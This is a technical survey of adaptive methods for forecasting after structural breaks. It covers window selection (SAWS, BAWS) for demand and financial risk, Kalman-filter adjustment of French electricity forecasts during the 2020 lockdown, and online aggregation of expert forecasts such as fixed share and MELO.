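Switching to SAWS would have reduced a hospital's cost by about 3% if it had been using the best fixed window, and by more than half if it had been using one of the worst. Since nobody knew in January 2019 which window would do best over the next five years, the larger savings are relevant too. The comparison includes only fixed windows, so it doesn't show how SAWS would do against exponential forgetting or an average over many windows.

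In the second experiment, a linear regression predicted daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from January 2016 to October 2020, using the day's minimum and maximum temperature, rainfall and solar exposure. The experiment compared SAWS with fixed windows of 1, 7, 14, 30, 180, 365 and 1,826 days. The 30-day window did best, and SAWS performed about as well, with the advantage that nobody had to find that window first.

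Simulated data show more clearly when changing the window helps. In one simulation, a regression's ten coefficients stayed constant for stretches of very different lengths. In the longest series, of 8,000 periods, the stretches cycled through lengths of 100, 450, 25 and 450 periods. A window short enough for the stretch of 25 wastes most of the data in a stretch of 450. SAWS had lower regret than all four fixed windows at every series length tested, from 250 to 8,000 periods.

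All of these results depend on a constant that Huang and Wang set by hand and multiply the thresholds by. It was 0.3 and 0.5 in the two simulations, 5 for the nurses and 10 for electricity. The right value even depends on the unit of measurement. If the hospital counted patients instead of nurses, every loss in the nurse problem would triple, and the same constant would lead to more rejections. A margin of 3% over the best fixed window could easily disappear with a worse constant. Huang and Wang list thresholds that adjust to the data as an open problem.

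### Rare losses and short windows

Banks face a similar problem when they estimate how much they could lose on their investments. Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the loss has a probability of at least α of not exceeding. If the one-day 95% VaR is $1 million, the loss exceeds $1 million on at most one day in twenty. Expected Shortfall (ES) at level α is the average of the VaR over all levels above α. For a continuous distribution, the 95% ES is the average loss on the worst 5% of days. Unlike VaR, ES measures how large the losses on those days are.

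The best number of nurses in New York is the 70% value at risk (VaR) of demand, which is its 70th percentile. The loss function for market VaR has the same form, but at the 95% level it penalises a market loss above the forecast 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Expected shortfall (ES) has no such loss function of its own, but VaR and ES have a joint one, which can still be used to compare windows.

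Short windows are riskier here than in the nurse problem because they contain so few of the large losses that determine VaR. A window of 250 trading days, about a year, contains on average 12.5 losses beyond the true 95% VaR, while a 20-day window contains one. If losses are independent, a 20-day window has a 36% chance of containing none. The estimate is then certain to be too low, and the bank holds too little capital. At the 99% level, even a 250-day window has an 8% chance of containing no such loss. For normally distributed losses, the variance of an estimated 95% VaR is about 4.5 times that of a mean estimated from the same window, and at the 99% level it is about 14 times. Market losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which generally makes these ratios larger.

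A long window has the opposite problem. When volatility rises suddenly, the calm days that still fill the window keep the estimate too low. International banking rules require at least 250 observations for some of these calculations but otherwise do not specify the window's length.

### Thresholds from resampled data

Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, keep the tests of SAWS but replace its hand-set thresholds. Their method, bootstrap-based adaptive window selection (BAWS), estimates from the data how large a gap noise alone would produce. For a window of i days it does the following:

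1. Draw i losses at random from the window, with replacement, so that some days appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the VaR, or the VaR and ES together, from this artificial sample.
3. Calculate how much worse this estimate scores on the actual window than the window's own estimate does.
4. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times and use the 90th percentile of these gaps as the threshold.

If the losses become more variable, the artificial estimates differ more and the threshold rises. For VaR alone, changing the unit does not affect the tests, because it rescales the gaps and thresholds by the same factor. The joint loss function for VaR and ES does not scale in proportion to the data, so the unit can affect which windows pass. The operator still has to choose the percentile, but 90% means roughly the same thing for any series, unlike a constant of 0.3 or 10. When losses depend on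 one another over time, BAWS draws blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated series of 2,000 observations, forecasting from observation 501 onwards. The first six designs had normal noise and a mean that either jumped or moved gradually. In the seventh, volatility changed from day to day, as it does in markets, and its long-run level rose halfway through. The table shows how far total expected loss exceeded that of the true 95% VaR, averaged over repeated runs.

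| Simulated change | BAWS | SAWS | Window of 250 | Window of 750 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in the mean | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 20.8 | 35.4 |
| Two jumps in the mean | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 54.5 | 72.6 |
| Two jumps, noise also changes | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 29.0 | 59.8 |
| Mean follows a sine wave | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 41.3 | 57.8 |
| Mean follows a random walk | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 26.1 |
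| Mean follows random growth | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| Volatility rises | 0.28 | 1.55 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

BAWS had the lowest loss in all three designs with jumps. When the mean wandered at random, the fixed window of 250 did slightly better. The rise in volatility was very large. The parameters imply that the typical daily movement grew from about 0.6% to about 3.2%, so the result is weak evidence about moderate changes.

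SAWS did poorly largely because of its constants. For the designs with jumps, Li and colleagues took the values from Huang and Wang's simulations. In the VaR forecasts these thresholds were often too high, so SAWS kept old data for too long. When the task was to forecast the mean, the same approach could make SAWS drop data too soon. With two jumps and constant noise, SAWS did better than BAWS, with a total of 22.6 compared with 41.7. But when the noise also grew, SAWS detected shifts that had not happened and repeatedly cut its window. Its total rose to 298, compared with 64 for BAWS. A constant that worked well at one noise level worked badly at another, which is the strongest argument for deriving the threshold from the data.

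### The S&P 500 from 2005 to 2025

Li and colleagues then forecast the daily VaR and ES of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The data start in January 2005, and the forecasts run from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They limited BAWS to windows of at most 1,000 days. They set the SAWS constant to 0.05, a tenth of its value in the simulated VaR forecasts, because daily market losses are small numbers. They do not state the risk level for this part. The table shows the average forecast loss multiplied by 100, which is a statistical score rather than an amount of money.

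| Period | BAWS | SAWS | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| COVID-19 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, BAWS had the lowest loss, 4% below the 250-day window and 2% below SAWS. During the financial crisis, both adaptive methods shortened their windows and did much better than any fixed one. Compared with the 250-day window, BAWS had an 11% lower loss and SAWS a 13% lower loss. SAWS also had the lowest loss in the pandemic, 4% below BAWS. In 2025, when new American tariffs unsettled the markets, the 750-day window did slightly better than BAWS, and using all the data was almost as good.

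Li and colleagues note that SAWS forecast sharper spikes in risk during the crises, which they interpret as overreaction to brief shocks. Yet this version of SAWS had the lowest loss in the two most severe episodes. Their charts date the crises to July 2007–December 2009, December 2019–December 2020 and January–October 2025. If the averages in the table cover the same dates, the remaining 3,600 or so days have an average loss of 1.95 for BAWS, 1.99 for the 250-day window, 2.02 for all data and 2.04 for SAWS, so SAWS did no better on those days than using all the data. On the same assumption, about three fifths of BAWS's total advantage over the 250-day window came from the period around the financial crisis.

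The differences in the pandemic were smaller, and the full record did slightly better than the latest 250 days. This may be because the full record still contained the extreme losses of 2008, while the 250-day window at the start of 2020 covered only a fairly calm year. This evidence comes from one index and three crises, and Li and colleagues do not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

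### False rejections and shifts that pass

Both methods depend on the threshold. They discard good data in quiet periods if it is too low and keep misleading data after a break if it is too high. BAWS gives the operator a meaningful scale for setting it, but the stated 90% applies to a single comparison, and each window has to pass many.

With the spacing of windows that Li and colleagues suggest, a 250-day window must pass around twenty comparisons. If each had a 10% chance of failing when nothing had changed, and the tests were independent, the window would fail at least one of them 88% of the time. The actual rate is lower because the windows overlap, so the tests tend to pass or fail together, and because the resampling overestimates how much two windows that share data should differ by chance. For a mean, a window compared with its own most recent half fails by chance only about 2% of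 the time. This rate approaches 10% when the longer window is many times as long as the shorter one.

An operator who wants to limit the chance of any false rejection can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With twenty tests and a total limit of 10%, each threshold moves from the 90th percentile to the 99.5th. Li and colleagues consider this too cautious for overlapping windows and don't use it in their experiments. They identify error control designed for such windows as future work.

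Their simulations show the harm done by false rejections. In the design with one jump, the mean rises from 1 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecaster who learned of the break at the first new observation and kept all the relevant data would accumulate an expected excess squared error of about 3. BAWS accumulated 17.9, SAWS 14.8 and the 250-day window 85.6. The average variance of the BAWS forecasts was 0.0079, the same as the variance of a mean of only 32 observations. Part of this variance arises because BAWS detects the break at different times in different runs, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes uses less data than it should. All their simulations include a change, so none measures how much error the method adds when conditions never change.

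Small shifts cause the opposite error, in which the tests keep old data that make the estimate worse. Suppose that the last three observations in the worked example had been 10, 12 and 11, a shift of 1 instead of 5. All eight observations would then pass every test. With noise of 1, the average of all eight has an expected squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.33 for the average of the last three.

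The same gap exists in longer series. With 25 observations since a break and a long record before it, the critical break size for a mean, above which the old data do harm, is about 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. The 90% threshold for the 25 new observations corresponds to a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, so old data will usually pass the test when the break is between these sizes. The loss from each miss is limited, because the threshold also limits how badly a window that passes can perform on recent data. But an undetected shift can keep adding to the loss for many periods.

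Li and colleagues prove that when the mean jumps once and the loss is squared error, BAWS eventually rejects a window that is much too long. The proof requires the threshold to stay below the squared size of the jump, so it covers only breaks that are large compared with the remaining noise. It gives no limit on false rejections and does not apply to VaR.

Dependence over time makes the threshold even harder to set. Huang and Wang assume that observations from different periods are independent, but volatile days in markets tend to follow one another. Drawing blocks of days preserves some of this pattern. Li and colleagues use 7-day blocks for a 250-day window and 10-day blocks for a 1,000-day window. But after the break in their volatility simulation, a shock to volatility takes about 69 days to fade by half. Ten-day blocks break up such long episodes, so a run of volatile days from an unchanged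 process can look like a shift. Shortening the window may still improve the forecast, but, as with economic series, a short window does not prove that a structural break occurred.

Rare losses are also difficult to handle because resampling can only repeat losses that the window already contains. If a calm 20-day window has no large loss, none of the artificial samples will either. The threshold can then be too low, and BAWS may reject a longer window because its VaR looks needlessly high on the calm days. Li and colleagues allow for a minimum window length to avoid very unstable estimates, which the operator must also choose.

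### A separate window for judging models

A hospital or bank with a working model also needs to know how well the model performs now. The average error over the past year is precise but may reflect earlier conditions, while the average over the past week is current but noisy. Han and colleagues choose the evaluation window separately from the training window, by applying their comparison of short and long averages to the model's series of past losses.

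This method gives each window a score that is the sum of two parts. The first is the noise expected in the window's average loss. The second measures bias, as the window's largest disagreement with any shorter window beyond what noise would explain. The method chooses the window with the smallest sum, so it weighs noise against bias directly instead of taking the longest window that passes every test, as SAWS does. The method's noise threshold uses the observed variance, so it adjusts to the data.

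To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the method to the difference between the models' losses in each period. The best window for this can be much longer than the best window for judging either model alone. Suppose one model's average error rises from 10 to 20 in a crisis while the other's rises from 12 to 22. Data from before the crisis are misleading about the current size of each model's error, but they are still good evidence that the first model is better by 2. If an error in the estimated difference leads to the wrong choice, the extra loss is at most the size of that error. With more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament in which the better model of each pair advances.

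This could help an operator choose between a fixed window and versions of SAWS with different constants, treating each as a candidate model. The operator would then have to score the candidates on data they were not trained on. SAWS itself does not keep training and scoring data separate, since it evaluates a long window on the same recent data used to compute the shorter window's decision.

The guarantee has a further limit for market risk. Han and colleagues assume that the loss lies within a known range, or at least that very large values are extremely rare. The daily losses in Li and colleagues' volatility simulation have heavier tails than even the weaker condition allows. A single crash can then dominate a risk model's average score, and a ranking based on a short window may depend mostly on which model happened to forecast high risk that day.

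## French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown: one model with one speed of adjustment

Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use, and producers plan their output from forecasts of demand. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, relies mainly on a type of model that it fits to several years of data. Such a model normally has an average error of about 1%, but in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdown the error was about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

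The lockdown, which closed nonessential businesses and kept most people at home, officially began at midday on 17 March 2020. Electricity demand fell, and its daily pattern came to resemble a Saturday's on every day of the week. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested several ways of adjusting the usual model to this structural break. They used half-hourly national demand from January 2012 to 7 June 2020 and fitted the model to the data up to August 2019. They count 16 March as the first day of the lockdown because behaviour had already changed by then.

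Retraining could not help at once. It needs enough outcomes from after the shift, as *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) points out. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, so each model gained only one new outcome a day. After a week, the model for 8 p.m. had seven lockdown outcomes and 2,800 from its original training period. Refitting it to all of them would have changed it little, and seven outcomes alone are too few to estimate the effects of each day of the week, the temperature and the season.

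### The additive model

The usual forecaster is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate effects of its inputs:

y_t = β₀ + f₁(x_t,1) + … + f_d(x_t,d) + noise.

Each f is a straight line, a set of fixed values (such as one for each day of the week) or a smooth curve. Fitting penalises sharp bends so that the curves do not follow noise in the data. The inputs in the French model include the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature now and over recent days, and demand one day and one week earlier.

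The model partly adjusts by itself because it uses past demand, so a fall today lowers tomorrow's forecast. But the size of that effect depends on the day of the week, and the model had learned it from normal weeks, in which demand rises from Sunday to Monday and drops from Friday to Saturday. In lockdown, demand differed much less between days of the week. The model kept forecasting too much demand, even with an additional correction based on its recent errors.

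### State, prediction, correction and gain

Obst and colleagues kept the fitted effects and gave each one a multiplier that could change over time. This left ten numbers to update, far fewer than the curves' coefficients. They updated them with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy observations.

The quantity being tracked is called the state. Here it consists of the ten multipliers, but the method is easier to follow when the state is a single level, such as average demand. The filter assumes that the level moves at each step by a random amount with variance Q, and that each outcome equals the level plus noise with variance σ². It stores an estimate of the level and the variance P of that estimate's error. Each step then works as follows:

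1. Prediction: use the current estimate as the forecast.
2. Correction: once the outcome arrives, add g times the forecast error to the estimate, where g = P/(P + σ²).
3. Uncertainty: replace P by (1 − g)P + Q, because the outcome has made the estimate more precise but the level may since have moved.

The number g, called the gain, is close to 1 when the estimate is very uncertain compared with the noise, and falls towards 0 as the estimate becomes more precise. When the gain is close to 1, the filter moves the estimate almost all the way to the latest outcome. With ten multipliers, P becomes a table of variances and covariances, and the filter mostly corrects the multipliers that are uncertain and have large effects that day.

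### The movement variance as a memory setting

After many steps, the gain settles at a value that depends only on the ratio of the two variances. Setting the old and new P equal gives

g²/(1 − g) = Q/σ².

The gain g settles at 0.095 when Q/σ² is 0.01, and at 0.010 when Q/σ² is 0.0001. From then on, the correction step is the same as exponential forgetting with γ = 1 − g. The memory length is therefore 1/g, or about 10 observations in the first case and 100 in the second. This is roughly the square root of σ²/Q, so making the memory ten times longer requires Q/σ² to be a hundred times smaller.

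Conversely, Wang and colleagues show that a forgetting factor implies a movement variance of (1/γ − 1) times the uncertainty remaining after the latest correction. For the level with a gain of 0.095, this again gives 0.01σ². With several coefficients, forgetting increases all their uncertainties by the same percentage, while a Kalman filter can give each coefficient its own speed. In both cases the operator normally fixes the speeds in advance.

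For example, in a later competition, described below, the researchers used data from before 2020 to choose how fast each effect in an additive model could change. The effect of smoothed temperature had a ratio of 2⁻⁸, which corresponds to a memory of about 16 days if that effect behaves like a single level. All the other effects had ratios of 2⁻¹⁴ or less, so their memories were at least 128 days, and three of them did not change at all.

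### Errors before and during the lockdown

Obst and colleagues compared several ways of setting the movement variance. The static filter sets it to zero. When this filter estimates a level, its gain shrinks as 1/t, so all past outcomes have equal weight. After eight years of daily outcomes, the gain is about 0.0003, and the filter hardly reacts to new ones. The dynamic filter uses fixed movement variances, chosen to make the outcomes in the training period as probable as possible. Trying 31 values for each of the ten multipliers would have required testing about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so the researchers changed one value at a time and kept the change that increased this probability most.

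Both filters also had a version with a declared break. On the first day of the lockdown, the researchers added a large variance, equal to that of the noise, to every multiplier. For a filter that estimates only a level, this raises the gain to 1/2 for the first outcome and 1/3 for the next. In the static filter, the old estimate then counts as much as one new day, so after a week its weight is 1/8. This almost completely resets the multipliers but leaves the curves unchanged.

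Fine-tuning also adjusts the curves. It starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps that reduce the error on lockdown data, stopping long before the model fits those few days closely. Only the coefficients on past demand changed noticeably. Monday's fell and Saturday's rose, as one would expect when all days become alike.

The last method used data from Italy, where the lockdown had begun a week earlier. The researchers fitted a similar model to Italian demand and fine-tuned it on data from 28 February onwards. They then scaled the resulting changes to French consumption and added them to the French model. The table shows root mean squared errors in megawatts (MW).

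| Method | 1 Sept–15 March | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model alone | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Exponential forgetting | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
| Static filter | 1,077 | 2,923 | 1,588 |
| Dynamic filter | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |
| Static filter, declared break | – | 1,954 | 855 |
| Dynamic filter, declared break | – | 1,902 | 854 |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 1,917 | 938 |
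| Adjusted from Italian data | – | 2,364 | 2,713 |
| Adjusted from Italy, then fine-tuned | – | 1,912 | 905 |

The dynamic filter reduced the error by 10% before the lockdown and by 21% in the lockdown's first month, so continuous adjustment was useful even in ordinary conditions. But the filter's speed of adjustment was based on years without a comparable break. Declaring the break reduced the first month's error by a further 19%. With the break declared, the static and dynamic filters performed almost equally, which suggests that the large correction at the start mattered much more than the speed of adjustment afterwards.

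Even the best filter had nearly twice its normal error in the first month. From mid-April its error in megawatts was lower than before the lockdown, partly because demand was lower. As a percentage of demand, however, the error was 1.62%, compared with 1.26% for the dynamic filter before the lockdown.

The Italian data helped most at the beginning, when there were almost no French lockdown data to learn from. On 16 and 17 March, the model adjusted with Italian data had an error of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a declared break and 3,005 MW for the additive model alone. Later the adjustment made the forecasts worse, because demand recovered sooner in Italy than in France.

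The researchers also combined the forecasts, using weights that depended on past errors. One forecast in the mixture treated every day as a Saturday. Its error in the first month was 3,970 MW, the worst of any method, yet including it lowered the error of the combination from 2,014 to 1,636 MW. It forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so their errors partly offset each other.

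These figures are somewhat optimistic for an operator, because the models used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts. Declaring the break also required information from outside the demand data. This was easy to get in March 2020 because the government announced the lockdown, but many structural breaks are not announced.

### The same filters ten months later

The same approach won a competition to forecast demand from 18 January to 16 February 2021 in an undisclosed place with about a million inhabitants. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) forecast each hour's demand 16 to 40 hours ahead by applying Kalman filters to a linear regression, an additive model and the last layer of a small neural network. The table shows mean absolute errors in megawatts, after a further correction that used errors from the latest 24 hours available.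 Average demand was about 1,100 MW.

| Filter | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Static | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Static, break on 1 March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Dynamic | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Dynamic, break on 1 March 2020 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| One speed, chosen on 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| VIKING (speed estimated online) | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

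Declaring a break in a static filter had worked well in the first weeks of the French lockdown, but here it made the additive model worse than having no filter. A likely reason is that the break erased what the filter had learned from three earlier winters, and the filter then gave the spring lockdown as much weight as the most recent weeks. The break did no lasting harm to the dynamic filter, because that filter could forget the spring.

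The linear regression and the additive model performed best with a faster speed of adjustment, chosen on data from 2020. De Vilmarest and Goude note that this speed was not the best choice on earlier data. One would expect the best speed to change after such a disruption.

During the competition the team repeatedly changed its mixture of forecasts by hand, for example by switching to a single model that had done well the week before. Its final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if the team had kept its first mixture throughout. A few weeks of results were too little evidence for such decisions, much as short evaluation periods made the choice of window erratic for economic series.

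### Estimating the speed online

VIKING, short for Variational Bayesian Variance Tracking, treats the movement and noise variances as hidden quantities that also change over time. *Viking* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2021) derives an update that alternates between the state and the variances. If the error left after a correction is larger than expected from the assumed noise, the estimated noise variance rises. If the state moved further than expected, the estimated movement variance rises, which raises the gain. The exact calculation is intractable, so the method approximates the joint distribution of state and variances by a product of simpler distributions.

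The update also lowers the gain when the movement variance is uncertain. Suppose that the noise variance is 1, that P is 1 before any movement, and that the movement variance is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The total uncertainty is then 1 or 3. An ordinary filter that used the average, 2, would have a gain of 2/3. VIKING averages the inverses, 1 and 1/3, and inverts the result, which gives a total of 1.5 and a gain of 0.6.

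This caution can reduce performance. In simulated data that followed the model's assumptions, with inputs drawn independently at each step, VIKING with a separate variance for each coefficient did worse than an earlier filter that estimates variances from a sliding window. VIKING did better in the other three designs, two of which violated the assumptions.

On the electricity competition data, VIKING's errors were within 3% of those of the fixed speed chosen on 2020 data. This is a good result for a method that sets its own speed automatically, although its designers had improved it after the competition. Part of the problem of choosing a speed remains, because the operator must still choose other settings, including how fast the variances may change.

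Wang and colleagues, whose own method uses many memory lengths at once, tested VIKING and two alternatives on daily French demand from 2019 to January 2021. The filters adjusted the weights on seven existing forecasts. One alternative, the variational Bayesian adaptive Kalman filter (VBAKF), directly estimates the uncertainty of the state before each forecast, along with the noise. Its forgetting factor controls how fast it discards old evidence about that uncertainty.

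The other alternative, the interacting multiple-model filter (IMM-KF), runs several Kalman filters with different fixed movement variances. After each outcome, it raises the probability of the filters that had given that outcome the highest likelihood, and it mixes the filters' estimates in proportion to their probabilities. It also assumes a fixed chance of switching between variances at each step, so the probability of a filter that has performed badly for years can rise again quickly.

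Wang and colleagues used five filters with different speeds of adjustment, with movement variances from 10⁻⁸ to 1. On 14 March 2020 the two slowest filters had a combined probability of 78%, and the middle one had 20%. The middle filter's probability rose to 53% by 17 March and 57% the next day. The mixture therefore responded to the lockdown within days without any information about it, but the two fastest filters gained very little probability.

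### Outliers and real movement

A single large error may come from an unusual day or from a lasting shift, which call for opposite responses. Suppose an IMM-KF contains a slow filter, whose forecast errors should have a standard deviation of 1, and a fast filter, whose errors should have a standard deviation of 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, both filters forecast the same value, and the fast filter starts with a probability of 5%. Now suppose the outcome is 4 units above the forecast.

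Under normal distributions, an error of this size is about 400 times as likely for the fast filter as for the slow one, so the fast filter's probability rises to 96%. The fast filter has a gain of 8/9, meaning it adjusts its estimate by 8/9 of the error, while the slow one hardly moves. The combined estimate therefore rises by 3.4. This corrects most of the error in one step if the level has shifted by 4, but if the outcome was an outlier, the next forecast is 3.4 too high for an ordinary day.

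Treating movement as noise causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a filter has a movement-to-noise ratio of 0.01 and the level shifts by 5, producing several large errors. If the method responds by raising its noise variance from 1 to 25, the ratio falls to 0.0004 and the gain to about 0.02. The memory length grows from 10 to 50 just when it should shrink, and correcting half the shift takes 35 steps instead of 7.

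VBAKF's results show how ambiguous the evidence can be. Wang and colleagues ran it on the same outcomes with three different forgetting factors. Around the start of the lockdown, the estimate of the state's uncertainty clearly increased only in the most responsive version, while it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in the other two.

A stronger response did not always improve the forecasts either. Wang and colleagues combined three versions of VIKING with the original forecasts, weighting each by its past performance. During the lockdown, the version whose variance could change fastest received 9% of the weight, and the slowest received 40%. The researchers suggest that faster adjustment reduced the bias after the break but made the forecasts more variable.

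Outliers can also affect a forecast through its inputs. In the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude noticed that their model had forecast too much demand on 5 February in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a local holiday, so they lowered their forecast for that day, by about 3.8% at midday. A week later they had to correct the recorded demand for 5 February, because their models used demand from a week earlier as an input. No estimate of the noise variance would have removed the outlier's effect through that input.

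### Learning the forgetting rate by gradient

Bennett and Clarkson (2022), in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*, choose how to weight old data without modelling how the state moves. Like the economists who chose a forgetting factor from past errors, they judge a weighting by the model's error on recent observations, which they reserve for validation. They calculate how a small change in the weighting would alter the fitted model and therefore the validation error, then adjust the weighting to reduce that error. This makes it practical to set several parameters at once, because they don't have to try every candidate.

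The simulations tested simple exponential forgetting and a more flexible curve with three parameters. The simulated series had 3,000 observations, of which 100 were used for validation. When the relation drifted steadily, the flexible curve had a mean squared error of 0.0028, against 0.0172 for equal weights. With no shift, its error was about 1% higher than with equal weights.

The gradient method did not always find a good setting. For exponential forgetting under the steady drift, it ended with an error of 0.0172, the same as with no forgetting, although a search over possible rates reached 0.0030. Bennett and Clarkson restarted the method from five random points to avoid such failures, but this was evidently not enough. They also leave continuous updating to future work. In their tests on financial data, the rate changed only every 150 days, which would be far too slow for the first weeks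 of a lockdown.

### Later use

Researchers have since applied these filters to other disruptions. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) used the static, dynamic and VIKING versions to forecast French demand during the 2022 energy crisis. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) applied a Kalman filter to regional demand in Great Britain, including during the pandemic, and to demand in seven American cities. In the British data, leaving out two hard-to-obtain explanatory variables hurt the adaptive model less than the fixed one, presumably because the filter made up for some of the missing information.

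*AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (Das, Brégère and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes researchers at EDF, reports the test closest to everyday operation. The team automated the choice of the additive model's formula and of the filter's movement variances, which stay fixed once the filter is running. The test used past French demand, with the delays of an operator who receives new data once a week. Every Monday at 8 a.m., the model received demand up to the previous Friday night, updated its multipliers and forecast the next seven days.

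On this schedule, the model would have been updated on Monday 16 March 2020, without any lockdown data, and not again until 23 March. Every forecast for the first week of lockdown would therefore have come from a model fitted only to earlier data. Changing the movement variance could not have corrected those forecasts, but a declared change in demand or evidence from Italy could have.

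## The same lockdown forecast with many memory lengths at once

In the first weeks of the French lockdown, a filter tuned on ordinary years adjusted too slowly, but a faster one would have made noisier forecasts in the years before. An operator can avoid choosing one speed by running several filters at once and adjusting their weights as results come in. Wang and colleagues do this with MELO (Memory-hedged Exponentially Weighted Least-Squares Online aggregation), which they tested on the same lockdown.

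### Prediction with expert advice

MELO builds on a branch of online learning called prediction with expert advice. An expert here is any source of forecasts, such as a model, a rule of thumb or the same model with a different memory length. At each step, the learner assigns every expert a weight and predicts the weighted average of their forecasts. The weights are zero or more and add up to one. Once the outcome is known, the learner calculates each expert's loss and revises the weights.

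The best-known rule multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's latest loss and η is a learning rate, and then rescales the weights so they add up to one again. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014) recall in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* that, with N experts, T steps and losses between 0 and 1, the best possible guarantee for regret against the best single expert is of order √(T ln N). This bound grows slowly with the number of experts, so going from 23 experts to 46 over 746 steps raises it by only about 10%.

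A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is a serious weakness after a structural break. Suppose three models forecast demand of 62, 64 and 67 gigawatts and actual demand is 57. Putting all the weight on the first model gives the smallest possible error, which is still 5 gigawatts. Models trained on normal years all forecast too much demand in lockdown, so reweighting them could not remove their shared bias. Obst and colleagues' combination improved when it included the Saturday forecast because that forecast was too low.

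Another solution is an affine combination, which allows an added constant and coefficients that are negative or don't sum to one. In the example, subtracting 7 from the second forecast gives exactly 57. But the constant and coefficients must be estimated from recent outcomes, which again requires choosing a memory length.

### Fixed share and the best sequence of experts

Ordinary exponential weighting also reacts slowly when the best expert changes. Suppose expert A has a loss of 0 and expert B a loss of 1 on each of the first 100 steps, after which their losses swap. With η = 1, B's weight has fallen to about e^(−100) by the swap, and it takes another 100 steps to match A's.

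Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced a remedy called fixed share. After each outcome it updates the weights in two stages:

v_i = w_i exp(−ηℓ_i) / Σ w_j exp(−ηℓ_j)

new w_i = (1 − α)v_i + α(1 − v_i)/(N − 1).

The first stage is exponential weighting. The second moves a fraction α of each expert's weight to the other experts, split equally. With α = 0.01 in the example, B's weight never falls below about 1.6%, and it is more than half the total four steps after the losses swap.

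The benchmark also changes. Herbster and Warmuth compare the learner with the best way of dividing the record into k + 1 segments and using one expert in each. When the loss per step is at most one, they show that the learner's extra loss is of order k log N + k log(L/k), where L is the loss of that best division. The formula does not include the length of the record.

*Fixed Share Forecaster* (Abernethy and Saint Croix, 2013) explains fixed share through "hyper experts", each of which follows one sequence of experts. There are far too many hyper experts to apply exponential weighting to each one directly. With 16 experts, 746 steps and three switches, there are about 3.7 trillion sequences. Fixed share stores only one number per expert, but it produces the same weights as the full calculation would if sequences with more switches started with less weight.

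The operator must still choose α, which is in effect a guess at how often the best expert changes. An α of 0.01 corresponds to a switch about once in 100 steps. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune α automatically, but the method needs more memory as the number of steps grows. A later variant, mixing past posteriors, makes it easier to return to an expert that did well before.

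Electricity forecasters adopted fixed share early. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, adapted it to experts that forecast only under certain conditions and used it to forecast Slovakian and French demand one day ahead. But fixed share averages the available forecasts, so it cannot correct a bias that all of them have.

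### Sixteen corrections and seven raw forecasts

MELO deals with the shared bias by adding new experts. It starts from seven base predictors, which Wang and colleagues trained on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left unchanged. The simplest repeats the previous day's demand. The others are a linear regression, an additive model of the kind EDF uses, two collections of decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM) and two neural networks.

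Each correction is a linear regression of actual demand on the seven forecasts and a constant. It estimates the eight coefficients by exponentially weighted least squares, which means minimising

Σ γ^(t−1−s) (y_s − a − b₁z_s,1 − … − b₇z_s,7)²

over all past days s, plus a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. Here z_s,1 to z_s,7 are the base forecasts for day s, and γ is the forgetting factor. If all the models start to forecast 5 gigawatts too much, the constant a can absorb the error, and if one model suddenly becomes unreliable, its coefficient can shrink.

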